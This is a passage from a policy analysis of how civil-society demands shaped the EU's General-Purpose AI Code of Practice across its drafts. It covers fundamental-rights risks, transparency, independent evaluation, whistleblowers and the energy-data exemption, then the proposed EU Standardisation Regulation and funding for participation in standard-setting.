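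Suppose a model used to rank job applicants marks down people with Roma surnames. Under the first draft, its provider would have had to assess this bias if it amounted to large-scale illegal discrimination. Under the third draft, the provider could have left discrimination off its list of risks and done nothing more about it under the safety chapter.

Sixteen organisations and individuals sent a letter of protest, *Civil society's urgent warning*, to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The signatories included 5Rights, CDT Europe, Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society. They objected that a process of discovering risks had become an "optional risk selection process". If a provider did not select a risk, outside assessors would not have to examine it, and the provider could refuse to share information about it with companies building on the model. They also warned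 that the code would become a poor basis for future standards.

The signatories answered three arguments for the third draft. The first was that the code should make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They replied that only one of the frameworks cited by the chairs seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias. This is a good answer because a company's own framework is weak evidence of what the law requires.

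The second argument was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems should address them. A hiring-software firm can test its product on real applications, but it cannot see how the underlying model was trained, and the signatories pointed out that some of these risks come from training. The Act places duties on both the firm and the model provider, so the firm's duty does not remove the provider's.

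The third argument, about the definition of systemic risk, was the strongest. Article 3(65) of the Act supports the letter by naming negative effects on fundamental rights, but it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The signatories argued from Article 51 that a model's impact could be enough without such capabilities, but that article determines which models fall under the rules, not which of their risks count as systemic. Recital 110 supports their argument better because it gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk, although a recital can only guide the interpretation of an article, not override it.

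The final code adopts a compromise between these readings. Providers must follow three steps:

1. List the risks that could stem from the model, based on five types. One type is risks to fundamental rights, and the examples include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
3. Decide which of the risks are systemic.

A provider must then assess and reduce any risk it identifies as systemic. It must also treat the four compulsory risks from the third draft as systemic, whatever the three steps show. One of these four risks, harmful manipulation, partly concerns rights because it covers influence that could undermine democratic processes.

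The signatories had asked Virkkunen to put rights "in the list of types of systemic risk", and the final code does almost exactly that. The provider in the hiring example must now consider bias when it draws up its list, but it can still conclude that the bias is not systemic, for instance because smaller models are also biased and so the problem is not specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT Europe's best evidence, that bias is common in existing models, could even support that conclusion. The final text also refers to non-discrimination without "large-scale" or "illegal", as CDT Europe wanted, but this change came only after discrimination had lost its place among the compulsory risks.

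Civil society plausibly influenced this partial reversal, and the evidence is better than for any other demand it made about the code. The groups made a specific request after the third draft, and the next public version moved in their direction. But according to the joint letter, representatives of the legislators who had negotiated the Act raised the same concern with Virkkunen in a letter published on 25 March. They could say with some authority what the Act was meant to cover, and some of them sat in the Parliament to which the Commission answers. The chairs may also have reread the Act and found its wording persuasive.

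### Sexual abuse material and intimate images

The chairs raised the subject of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images before anyone commented on their text, by asking participants in the first draft how the code should deal with them. CDT Europe answered that both should be on the list of systemic risks. It noted that such material had turned up in training data and that models trained on it could produce more. Existing detection tools mostly recognise images known to investigators, so they miss newly generated ones. CDT Europe added that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk, and that many AI developers had voluntarily signed principles against image-based abuse.

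The chairs never made either harm compulsory. They named both in the third draft's optional appendix, and the final code lists them as examples of risks to consider in the first of the three steps. The joint letter called the third draft a "downgrading" of these protections, which fits discrimination better than abuse images, which had no compulsory status to lose. Civil society plausibly helped to get the two harms named in the code, but the chairs might have included them anyway, given their own question.

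The Act limits what a compulsory listing could have achieved, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Many image generators need far less computing than the Act's threshold for presuming such risk, and people can run them on their own machines. The chapter would not have covered those models even if CDT Europe had got everything it asked for.

### What providers tell the public and other companies

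The code distinguishes between information for authorities, for companies that build on a model, and for the public. In the first draft, signatories were only "encouraged to consider" publishing their technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models had to publish their safety frameworks and a safety report on each model, but they could remove information that would increase systemic risk or reveal more commercial secrets than its public value justified.

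Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes a duty to document technical information and provide it to authorities on request. After the third draft, CAIDP complained that providers would have to publish only their contact details, while publishing meaningful information about data, models and results was optional. It wanted the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". Transparency was also one of two main subjects in the comments from BEUC, a consumer organisation, although it welcomed a new rule that providers keep their documentation form for ten years after withdrawing a model.

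CAIDP's complaint was somewhat overstated, because the Act separately obliges every provider to publish a summary of its training content. The third draft's safety chapter also provided for some publication. But CAIDP was right about the technical documentation, and the final code did not change on this point. It requires providers to publish contact details and encourages them to consider publishing more. Providers of the most capable models must also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The first draft had no such condition and required providers to publish the documents themselves, with redactions.

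The chairs have a partial defence in the Act, because Article 53 requires providers to give technical documentation to authorities and downstream companies but does not mention giving it to the public. BEUC accepted that the Act limited the code but argued that it left "ample margin" for more consumer protection. BEUC's argument is convincing on publishing documentation, since the chairs' own first draft included a stronger duty.

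The first draft reserved several items for authorities, including how the provider had checked its data for bias and what its tests had shown. CDT Europe asked that downstream companies, which build products on general-purpose models, receive these too, along with an explanation of each test's limits. The final documentation form still gives only authorities the methods for detecting bias. The chairs followed the Act's annexes, which require this information for the AI Office but do not list it among the items for downstream companies.

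This refusal matters more given the argument that downstream companies should handle risks to rights. The hiring-software firm must deal with bias in its product, but the code does not entitle it to know how the model's provider looked for bias.

CDT Europe did better on a point that mattered to open-source developers. The first draft set out minimum contents for an "acceptable use policy", the rules on what people may do with a model. CDT Europe objected that most open-source licences do not restrict uses and that the Act requires providers to disclose such a policy only if they have one. The final code lets a provider state that it has none. Civil society plausibly influenced this change, but companies that release open models also wanted it, and the Act's wording supported them.

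### Outside evaluators

Companies usually know their models best, but they also gain from favourable test results. The code's first draft therefore required "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators before release. It also proposed open-ended testing by outsiders, including representatives of civil society, to look for dangers the company had not thought of.

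The requirement for outside testing stayed in the code through every draft. In the final version, providers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one already shown to be safe, or the provider searched early and could not find anyone qualified. After release, providers must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model for research on systemic risk.

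This goes further than the Act, whose Recital 114 accepts either internal or independent external testing. Civil society may have helped the requirement survive opposition from companies that thought the code exceeded the law. But the evidence does not support a claim that civil-society groups introduced it. The requirement was already in the first draft, before participants could comment on any text, and several chairs were AI researchers with their own reasons to want independent tests.

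The narrower complaint in the joint letter was that assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. The final code kept this limit. If the provider in the hiring example decides that bias is not a systemic risk, it does not have to hire anyone to test for it. The return of fundamental rights to the first step makes such an omission less likely, so the groups indirectly gained something on external assessment.

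### Whistleblowers

The first draft made a general promise to protect whistleblowers, but its only specific measure was that signatories would tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. The chairs asked participants what else to include. By the third draft, the code had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers of the mailbox every year.

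The final code has no specific commitment to non-retaliation. Measure 8.3, on "healthy risk culture", includes non-retaliation as one example of how a company might show that it has such a culture. A provider that retaliated against an employee would still find it hard to claim a healthy risk culture, but the AI Office would have to argue that the provider had breached this general duty rather than a specific commitment. The European Commission's report on how to interpret Commitment 8 covers Measure 8.3 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the division of responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification.

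The chairs may have thought a separate whistleblower commitment unnecessary. Article 87 of the Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to anyone who reports an infringement, whether or not their company signs the code. However, the directive may not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous capability that breaks no rule, which the third draft's commitment clearly did.

Neither CDT Europe's comments nor the joint letter dealt with whistleblowers, so a claim that either led to the stronger third draft is unsupported. Other participants answered the chairs' open question, and some probably asked for what the third draft contained.

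### The exemption for energy data

The Act requires a provider to document its model's known or estimated energy consumption. If consumption is unknown, the provider may base its figure on the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The first draft of the code called for information on the energy consumed, the location and energy sources of the hardware, and estimated emissions. Only authorities would have seen this information.

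The final documentation form is narrower. It has a field for the energy used in training, measured or estimated in megawatt-hours. If a provider cannot estimate this because its hardware or computing supplier has not given it critical information, it can leave out the figure and state which information is missing.

An example shows why this exemption is hard to justify. Suppose training took 5 × 10^25 operations on chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or about 35 million chip-hours. If each chip drew 1 kilowatt, including cooling, training used about 35,000 megawatt-hours. If the cloud company refuses to reveal the power draw, but engineers think it was between 0.7 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the provider can still report a range of about 24,000 to 52,000 megawatt-hours. This is a rough estimate, but the Act expressly accepts estimates based on computing resources.

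Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act since its drafting, called the exemption a loophole within three weeks of the code's publication. He urged the Commission to correct it when assessing whether the code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission found the code adequate in early August 2025 and left the exemption in place.

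Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption contradicted the binding text of the Act and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission argued in its defence that it could judge the code only as a whole. This left open whether he was right about energy, and it meant that any single conflict with the Act could survive if the rest of the code was good enough.

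Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened case 3162/2025/MIK in February 2026, asking the Commission to clarify that position and to respond on the energy requirements themselves. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's announcement.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 with an announcement encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data. The announcement supports Lagodinsky's aim but does not bind the Commission, and the exemption remains in the code. A provider that relies on the exemption still has the underlying duty in Article 53, but the AI Office is unlikely to pursue a signatory for using it.

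The exemption has a practical defence. A small developer that rents computing power may depend on a much larger cloud company for data, and a guess could mislead more than a missing figure. Requiring developers to report a range and the assumptions behind it would have met that concern and still given the AI Office an estimate.

Better measurement could make the exemption less important. In April 2026 the Commission asked AI developers to contribute to a study of energy use that might also lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The academic paper *AI, Climate, and Transparency* recommends reporting the cumulative energy use of servers and making the figures public. It also proposes interpreting the Act to cover the energy models consume when people use them, since the code's energy figure covers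 only training.

Environmental organisations were hardly visible in this dispute. None signed the joint letter, which was about rights and children, and the complaint to the Ombudsman came from a politician. ECOS has an official role in standardisation but had none in drafting the code. Some environmental groups may have commented during the drafting without publicising it, but the claim that they influenced the energy provisions is unsupported.

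### The six demands compared

| Demand | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk | Discrimination compulsory; other rights optional | Discrimination still compulsory | All rights optional | Providers must consider rights, then decide whether a risk is systemic | Partly met; influence plausible |
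| Include sexual abuse material and intimate images | Open question | Not compulsory | Named in the optional appendix | Named as examples to consider | Partly met; influence plausible |
| Publish more about models | Safety frameworks and reports, with redactions | Documentation for authorities on request | Contact details; some safety information | Contact details; safety summaries where necessary | Not met; weaker than the first draft |
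| Have outsiders assess models, including for rights | Independent testing before release | Independent testing kept | Independent assessment, with exceptions | Independent evaluation of identified risks, with exceptions | Kept but not widened; influence plausible |
| Protect whistleblowers | General promise; staff told of a mailbox | Protection kept | Separate commitment not to retaliate | An example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker than the third draft; influence unsupported |
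| Require energy data from every provider | Energy, location, sources and emissions | Energy data kept | Part of a standard form | Training energy, with an exemption | Not met; influence unsupported |

None of the verdicts is "documented", because the public versions of the code show when the text changed but not whose comments the chairs were considering at the time.

### What companies sought and what they got

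Meta and Google both thought the code went beyond the Act. When Meta confirmed in July 2025 that it would not sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures far outside the law's scope. Google decided to sign, though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower product approvals and exposure of trade secrets.

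Companies gained a simpler code. The first draft had three levels of obligation, the lowest being "key performance indicators" that would have given the AI Office specific things to check. The third draft consisted of 18 commitments with measures under them, and its chairs said they had focused on simplifying and clarifying the text. Providers also gained more control over which risks to treat as systemic, and could publish summaries of safety documents instead of redacted versions. The first draft listed automated AI research as a separate systemic risk, but it is not one of the four compulsory risks in the final code.

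Rightsholders and AI providers each gained and lost on copyright. The first draft required providers to check how third parties had obtained the data sets they supplied, and to publish information about how they respected authors' refusals to have their work used. The final code drops the check and only encourages providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. But it requires them to have a contact point for rightsholders' complaints, which the first draft had encouraged but not required. CAIDP warned in its comments on the third draft that vague wording was lowering expectations on copyright.

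Companies did not get everything they wanted. The code kept independent evaluation and the duty to reduce the four compulsory risks. The first draft already let providers remove sensitive commercial information, so Google's concern about trade secrets had less effect than it might appear. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the chairs did not concede everything that mattered to Meta.

Pressure from companies is one explanation for the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. The signatories of the joint letter believed this, and wrote that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code". The timing is consistent with it, since providers met the chairs in separate workshops in January, between the second and third drafts. But there is no public record of what the providers asked for in those meetings, and the chairs had openly given other reasons.

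Those reasons may have been sincere. In the first draft, the chairs were still asking what makes a risk systemic and which risks deserved priority, so they had not settled the matter when they put discrimination on the list. A researcher who worries most about catastrophic misuse could read "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65) and remove discrimination without prompting from Google. The two explanations can also overlap, since the chairs and the companies both wanted compliance to be easier.

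US government pressure explains less. The American mission's letter against the code became public in late April 2025, about six weeks after the third draft, so it cannot have caused the changes made in March, though earlier American criticism of EU technology law may have influenced the Commission. The chairs restored some protection for fundamental rights when US pressure was most visible. If that pressure did affect the last months of drafting, it more likely hurt the whistleblower commitment, although no public evidence connects the two.

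### Civil society's verdicts and the code in practice

Groups judged the final code differently depending on what they compared it with. WITNESS considered it more balanced than the earlier drafts, while the European Partnership for Democracy remained critical. On fundamental rights, WITNESS's view is fair if the final code is compared with the March 2025 draft. Compared with the first draft, the result is mixed, because providers must now consider a wider range of rights but no longer have to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk.

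The joint letter's signatories protested against the third draft but acknowledged "many gains". They wanted compromise to stop short of anything that would keep the code from implementing the Act faithfully. By that standard, the final text on fundamental rights is defensible, since it follows the Act's definition more closely than the third draft did. The energy exemption fails the standard because it lets a provider omit something the Act requires.

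The concessions to civil society do not seem to have made the code unacceptable to industry, since it received 21 full signatures. Google signed even though fundamental rights had returned to the compulsory process, and even xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which contains most of the disputed provisions. The chairs could probably have kept a little more, such as the separate whistleblower commitment, without losing many signatories, although nobody can test this now.

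xAI also provided an early example of the harms that CDT Europe had wanted on the list. In January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which was already enforceable, whereas the Commission could not yet impose fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The case weakens the argument that such harms can be left to the companies that build systems, since here one group of companies supplied the model, the chatbot and the platform.

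The Commission's first publicly known inquiries since it gained the power to fine model providers concerned safety incidents. It has also drafted procedural rules that would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, according to Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. The AI Office could therefore still open a case if an organisation found evidence in 2030 that a provider had ignored a risk to fundamental rights in 2026.

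That evidence will be hard to find because providers tell the AI Office which risks they have identified as systemic, but the public sees at most a summary. A group that fought to bring discrimination back into the process may not be able to learn whether any provider considered it, or why the provider decided it was not systemic.

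## Proposals to change the rules of participation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. It would replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs CEN, CENELEC and the national standards bodies and is the legal basis for the grants to the Annex III organisations. The proposal would give outsiders more information about who writes standards, but its main aim is to produce standards faster. KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standardisation, reports in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the Commission counts delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. At a hearing in March, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, called the revision a core element of the Commission's competitiveness programme, according to the EESC's summary, *Revision of the EU Standardisation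 Framework* (2026).

In its 2025 evaluation, the Commission criticised both the slow delivery of standards and the narrow range of people who help write them, according to the European Parliament briefing *European product act* (Ashton, 2026).

The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. They adopted the current regulation in October 2012, nearly seventeen months after the Commission proposed it. At the same pace, they would adopt the new one around March 2028, three months after the AI Act's first high-risk rules start to apply. That would be too late for most of the first AI standards, but the new regulation could govern their revision.

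### What would change for societal groups

The table combines the Commission's announcement, reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), with details from organisations that reacted to the proposal.

| Subject | Proposed change | Likely effect on societal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | An annex of stakeholder organisations remains | Little for groups outside it |
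| Place in committees | Stronger duties on standards bodies to ensure effective participation | No sign of a vote |
| Transparency | A public list of participants for each standard | Easier to check who wrote it |
| Deadlines | Clearer deadlines for requested standards; the average falls from six years to four | Less time, or less waiting |
| Interim outputs | They could support conformity before the full standard is ready | Legal effect may come before outsiders can comment |
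| Other developers | The Commission could also send requests to designated organisations | More bodies to follow |
| Common specifications | A "targeted fallback" with clearer conditions | More decisions made inside the Commission |
| Access | Free repositories of standards developed under EU law | No need to buy the final text |

The wording on participation may matter less than it seems. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Parliament and Council, 2012) requires the European standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" participation. A duty to ensure it would be stronger, but someone would have to measure whether participation was effective, and the announcement includes no test for this. Three small-business organisations, SBS, SMEunited and the builders' confederation EBC, think the proposal broadly upholds the current framework for including stakeholders. If they are right, ANEC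 and ETUC will continue to participate without a vote.

EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that the same three organisations fear the proposal limits small firms' representatives to "requested standards and standardisation deliverables", meaning work the Commission has ordered. If the limit also applies to civil-society organisations, ECOS might lose support for work on JTC 21's environmental metrics, which the Commission did not request, and ETUC might lose support for challenging standards on managing workers. The three organisations want the EU to keep paying for experts in both European and international work. SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), dated 3 December, welcomed the proposal's objectives but repeated their call for stronger representation.

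ANEC and ECOS made their demands while the Commission was still preparing its proposal. ECOS submitted its *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision* (2025) ten months before the proposal appeared.

#### A public list of participants

*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technologies organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, describes the new transparency duty, under which standards bodies would have to publish a list of all stakeholders who take part in developing each standard. This is close to what Corporate Europe Observatory had demanded for JTC 21, and it would give the Commission a legal means to pursue the openness the European Ombudsman asked for in November.

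The standards bodies would pay for the list of participants, which should cost little because they already register every expert. They may object that experts will speak less freely once outsiders know they are there. That would be a good reason not to publish who said what, but the list would not include that information. A more serious weakness is that the list could name a consultancy without naming the client paying it. Parliament could fix this by requiring consultants to declare their clients' sector.

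#### Free access to finished standards

The repositories would put the Court of Justice's rulings on access into legislation. They would also let anyone compare a standard's enquiry draft with its final text, which would make influence easier to judge than it was for EN 18286. But the small-business organisations describe the free texts as "referenced standards", which suggests that drafts would stay on sale. Groups in some countries would then still have to pay for a draft before they could comment on it.

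Standards bodies would lose income from sales if standards were free to read. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, wants the law to provide for compensation, according to Ashton. SBS and its partners fear that the money will come from the budget that supports participation. Civil society would be worse off if that happened, because it would have fewer people to help write standards, even though it could read all of them.

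#### Standards from other organisations

Under the proposal, the Commission could send requests to "designated" standards developers as well as to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and open standards, has long wanted a system that suits software better. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on the organisation's behalf and expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, whose article follows Adach's, adds that organisations without official EU recognition develop many of the most important computing standards, often through open procedures.

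Some of these organisations may be easier to join than a national mirror committee. But ANEC's right to attend any working group comes from its arrangements with CEN and CENELEC, and a new developer might not offer a similar right. An organisation with one expert would also have to follow another set of rules and another calendar. SBS and its partners warn of fragmentation for a similar reason. The Commission could reduce the problem by designating only organisations that give the Annex III organisations at least the rights they have now.

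#### Interim outputs

A provider that has to comply before a standard is ready could rely on an interim document. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, said that citing technical specifications could give small firms a presumption of conformity sooner. This would help companies with no legal department, especially after the delays to the AI standards.

CEN can approve a technical specification without a public enquiry. If the Commission cited one on bias as an interim text, a supplier of hiring software could gain legal protection by following a document that equality organisations outside the committee had never seen. Companies would then build their procedures around it and resist changes in the full standard. An interim text should therefore expire after a fixed period, and the standards body should open it to comment on the day it is published.

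### Whether faster standards leave less time

How a faster process would affect small organisations depends on which part gets shorter. In the earlier example, an expert who follows two working groups works an assumed 110 days a year, at an assumed cost of €48,000. Over six years, that comes to 660 days and €288,000.

If the committee holds the same discussions over four years instead of six, the expert must work 165 days a year, three-quarters of a full-time post, at a yearly cost of about €72,000. The total cost is unchanged, but an organisation that can only afford half a post has to miss a third of the work. If the reform removes a third of the work, the expert still works 110 days a year, and the total cost falls to €192,000. A four-year project is also easier to explain to a foundation than a six-year one.

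Ashton reports that Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants binding time limits for standardisation requests (nine to twelve months) and for citations. These would mostly speed up the Commission's work without disadvantaging civil society. Orgalim also suggests removing translation periods and shortening voting periods. Removing translation would make it harder for a national consumer association to consult members who do not read technical English. But it might also stop national comment periods from outlasting the European one, as Germany's did for EN 18286.

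Shorter voting periods would do the most harm. If a twelve-week enquiry were cut to eight weeks, an expert who works on drafts one day a week would have eight days instead of twelve. If two eight-week enquiries ran at the same time, the expert would have four days for each draft, and one draft might be as long as the 71-page risk-management standard. A mirror committee that meets monthly might discuss a draft only once before voting.

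The rejection of EN 18286 at enquiry suggests that moving quickly at this stage may not save time. Broader participation might not have prevented that vote, but objections are easier to resolve when they are raised in a working group than in a ballot.

Some employers also want limits on speed. *Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* (2026), by the German employers' confederation BDA, accepts faster procedures only if stricter deadlines do not reduce quality or transparency. A sensible rule would set a minimum of twelve weeks for every enquiry, limit how many a committee may open at once, and leave the two years to be saved elsewhere.

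The expected savings are much larger than the cost of funding more participation. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, estimates them at €300 million a year. Doubling the EU's 2026 budget for the four Annex III organisations would cost another €5.8 million, about 2% of those savings. But companies would receive the savings, while the grants would come from the EU budget.

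### Common specifications instead of standards

The AI Act already lets the Commission write common specifications if standards arrive late or do not protect rights well enough. The Commission has been extending this power to other product laws through a separate package, Omnibus IV. The legislators reached a political deal on the package on 9 June 2026.

Under that deal, as Ashton describes it, the Commission may skip the request to the standards bodies only "as a measure of last resort". It must then attach to its draft a report explaining which alternatives it tried and why they failed. The power lasts 48 months. The deal also encourages, but does not oblige, the Commission to publish details of third parties who help with the drafting. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ points out that the October proposal contains a different procedure, and wants the Commission to settle on one.

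A common specification has advantages for civil-society groups. The Commission adopts it as EU legislation, so it is published free in every official language. EU law on access to documents covers the Commission's drafts, and Article 41 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum, where civil society has seats. The decision-makers are also answerable, at least indirectly, to the European Parliament.

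The group loses its place in the drafting. ANEC can argue over a sentence in a JTC 21 working group for months, but it has no right to sit with Commission officials while they write. Consultation on a nearly finished text would put everyone in the position of an outsider commenting at a public enquiry. Ashton reports a similar complaint from industry, which wants to keep its leading role in standardisation and finds the process for common specifications unclear.

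*Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), says that unresolved copyright questions affect whether the specifications will be accessible and compatible with international standards. It also warns that expanding the use of common specifications before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

Common specifications are a poor substitute for a standard on testing neural networks, because the Commission would bear the cost of writing them and lacks the engineers to replace JTC 21. They are much better suited to a short list of political choices, such as which groups a provider must compare when it tests hiring software. JTC 21 could then write the test methods. Article 41 currently allows this division of work only if the Commission first establishes that the standards have failed.

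### Keeping decisions about rights out of committees

ANEC and BEUC argued in 2024 that standards bodies should not decide questions about rights. Legislators or public authorities would make those decisions instead, and the public would pay for the additional work. This would address a problem that more seats for civil society cannot solve, because even a balanced committee would still be private.

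ANEC has since proposed a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission to do part of this task. Its legal and technical experts would assess standards against fundamental rights. Ashton describes it as a replacement for the current harmonised standards system, but somebody else would presumably still draft the standards that the experts assess. The experts could reject a standard that allowed a provider to tolerate any level of bias, but they would need legal power to set a threshold, such as requiring women's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times men's.

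The Commission can reply that it already reviews drafts. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether it was risky to leave fundamental rights to private stakeholders, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that combining rights with product safety might look like a new challenge. It pointed to the measures on inclusiveness and expertise in its standardisation request. These measures affect who advises the drafters, so they do not address ANEC and BEUC's objection to who makes the decisions.

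The October proposal includes an Expert Centre on European Standardisation, which would provide "strategic steering" and coordinate policies, The Brussels Times reported. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ thinks the proposal needs more detail on the centre's appointments and working methods. ANEC could use this lack of detail to ask Parliament for a fundamental-rights unit in the centre, with staff whom the officials responsible for speed could not overrule. Without such a guarantee, a centre created for competitiveness is unlikely to provide an independent check on rights.

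Business organisations share some of this concern. BusinessEurope wants the Commission to check legislative proposals and standardisation requests at the earliest stage of drafting, partly to avoid delegating political issues to standards committees. With such a check on the AI Act, the Commission could have considered, before JTC 21 started work, who would decide the acceptable level of bias. BusinessEurope also wants the check to cover whether requirements are technically feasible, so it could equally be used to remove demanding ones.

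BDA wants the law to exclude in-house personnel management from standardisation, because the German constitution reserves this field for employers and unions. ETUC holds a similar view of the ISO projects on managing workers. An exclusion would protect collective bargaining, but if it were worded too broadly, a company could argue that it also rules out the advice in EN 18286's enquiry draft to consult workers about AI used in recruitment.

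The practical difficulty with all these ideas is that somebody has to answer the questions before providers must comply. If standards do not answer them and legislators do not act, each company will choose its own answers, at least until a court rules. In the interim, requiring companies to publish their test results, as Laux and his colleagues proposed, would be better than having no rule.

### Paying for more participants

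In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed widening eligibility for the Annex III grants, paying for more individual experts and creating a support hub. These proposals address the shortage of people and money.

Wider eligibility would most help groups that work on discrimination, children's rights or privacy, none of which has its own place among the four funded interests. The October proposal could have added a fifth interest, but the description by SBS and its partners suggests that it leaves the framework largely unchanged. The existing organisations have reason to be wary of newcomers, because funding another organisation would reduce their shares unless the budget grew. If a fifth organisation received 10% of an unchanged budget of €5.8 million and the other shares shrank in proportion, ANEC's indicative share would fall from €1.74 million to €1.57 million and ETUC's from €580,000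 to €522,000. ANEC has asked the legislators to name the present Annex III organisations as beneficiaries, which would protect their income but could make it harder to admit others.

Paying individuals would be quicker, because a discrimination lawyer could apply without collecting mandates from 18 countries. Twenty experts at €48,000 each would cost €960,000 a year, about a sixth of the Annex III budget. The main objection is that an individual answers to no members, and a consultant could take the money while also working for AI companies. Funders could require applicants to declare their other clients and provide a letter from a non-profit organisation that will use their work. Funders would also have to stop requiring experience in standardisation.

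A support hub would help organisations that do not know where to begin. CEN and CENELEC (2025) named lack of awareness and knowledge of the system among the biggest barriers to participation. They have responded with education, including a project that improves teaching about standards at universities. A hub could offer more immediate help, such as explaining a draft to ten organisations at once and turning their concerns into proposed clauses. ANEC's task force already does this for consumer groups on a small scale. But a hub cannot replace an expert who attends the meetings, and if the EU funded it from the existing grants, organisations might receive better advice but have nobody to act on it.

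In January 2025 a work stream of the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises the Commission, began discussing participation in work on the international standards that CEN and CENELEC can adopt. The Annex III organisations want national funding schemes, under which governments would pay part of the cost. Groups in countries that are poorer or less interested might get nothing.

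Funding also does not help an organisation that a committee refuses to admit. EU law does not bind ISO or IEC, and members from other continents may see little reason to give more seats to groups the EU funds. The Commission still has some influence because it decides which standards to cite. It could refuse to rely on an international text for a requested standard unless the Annex III organisations had been able to attend the meetings. European drafters might then have to start again, which would conflict with the aim of finishing in four years.

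### What could carry over to codes of practice

The new regulation would not cover codes of practice, which the AI Office organises under Article 56 of the AI Act. The AI Office could still adopt some of the same ideas without new legislation for the review due by July 2027.

A public list of participants would be the easiest change to adopt, since the Commission has already published one for its code on labelling AI-generated content. Minimum comment periods would help small organisations more. Allowing six weeks for comments on each of the second and third drafts of the general-purpose AI code would have added 38 days in total, much less than the three months the chairs then spent finishing the text in private. The AI Office has more reason to hurry than CEN and CENELEC because AI models change quickly, but that is a reason to shorten the private stages before the comment periods.

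Paying for expertise would need a new budget line. At the earlier estimate of €12,000 per organisation for commenting on three drafts, supporting 20 organisations would cost €240,000. The AI Office should not choose the recipients, since it also runs the process they may want to criticise. A hub with its own selection panel could distribute the money for work on both the standards and the code, so that an organisation could use the same expert on bias for a JTC 21 draft and for the code.

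An independent review of rights could also work for a code if it took place before the text was final. Reviewing each draft would give the chairs time to correct a conflict like the energy exemption, whereas finding one after publication would achieve little.

Annex III status would be less useful in the code of practice, because the code's plenary has no committees to join and takes no votes. A right to file formal Opinions would also add little, because the chairs could ignore an Opinion as easily as a survey response. Groups would gain more from a written answer to each substantial comment. JTC 21's working groups already decide on comments one by one, and the AI Office could ask the chairs to publish their reasons, grouped by subject to keep the work manageable.
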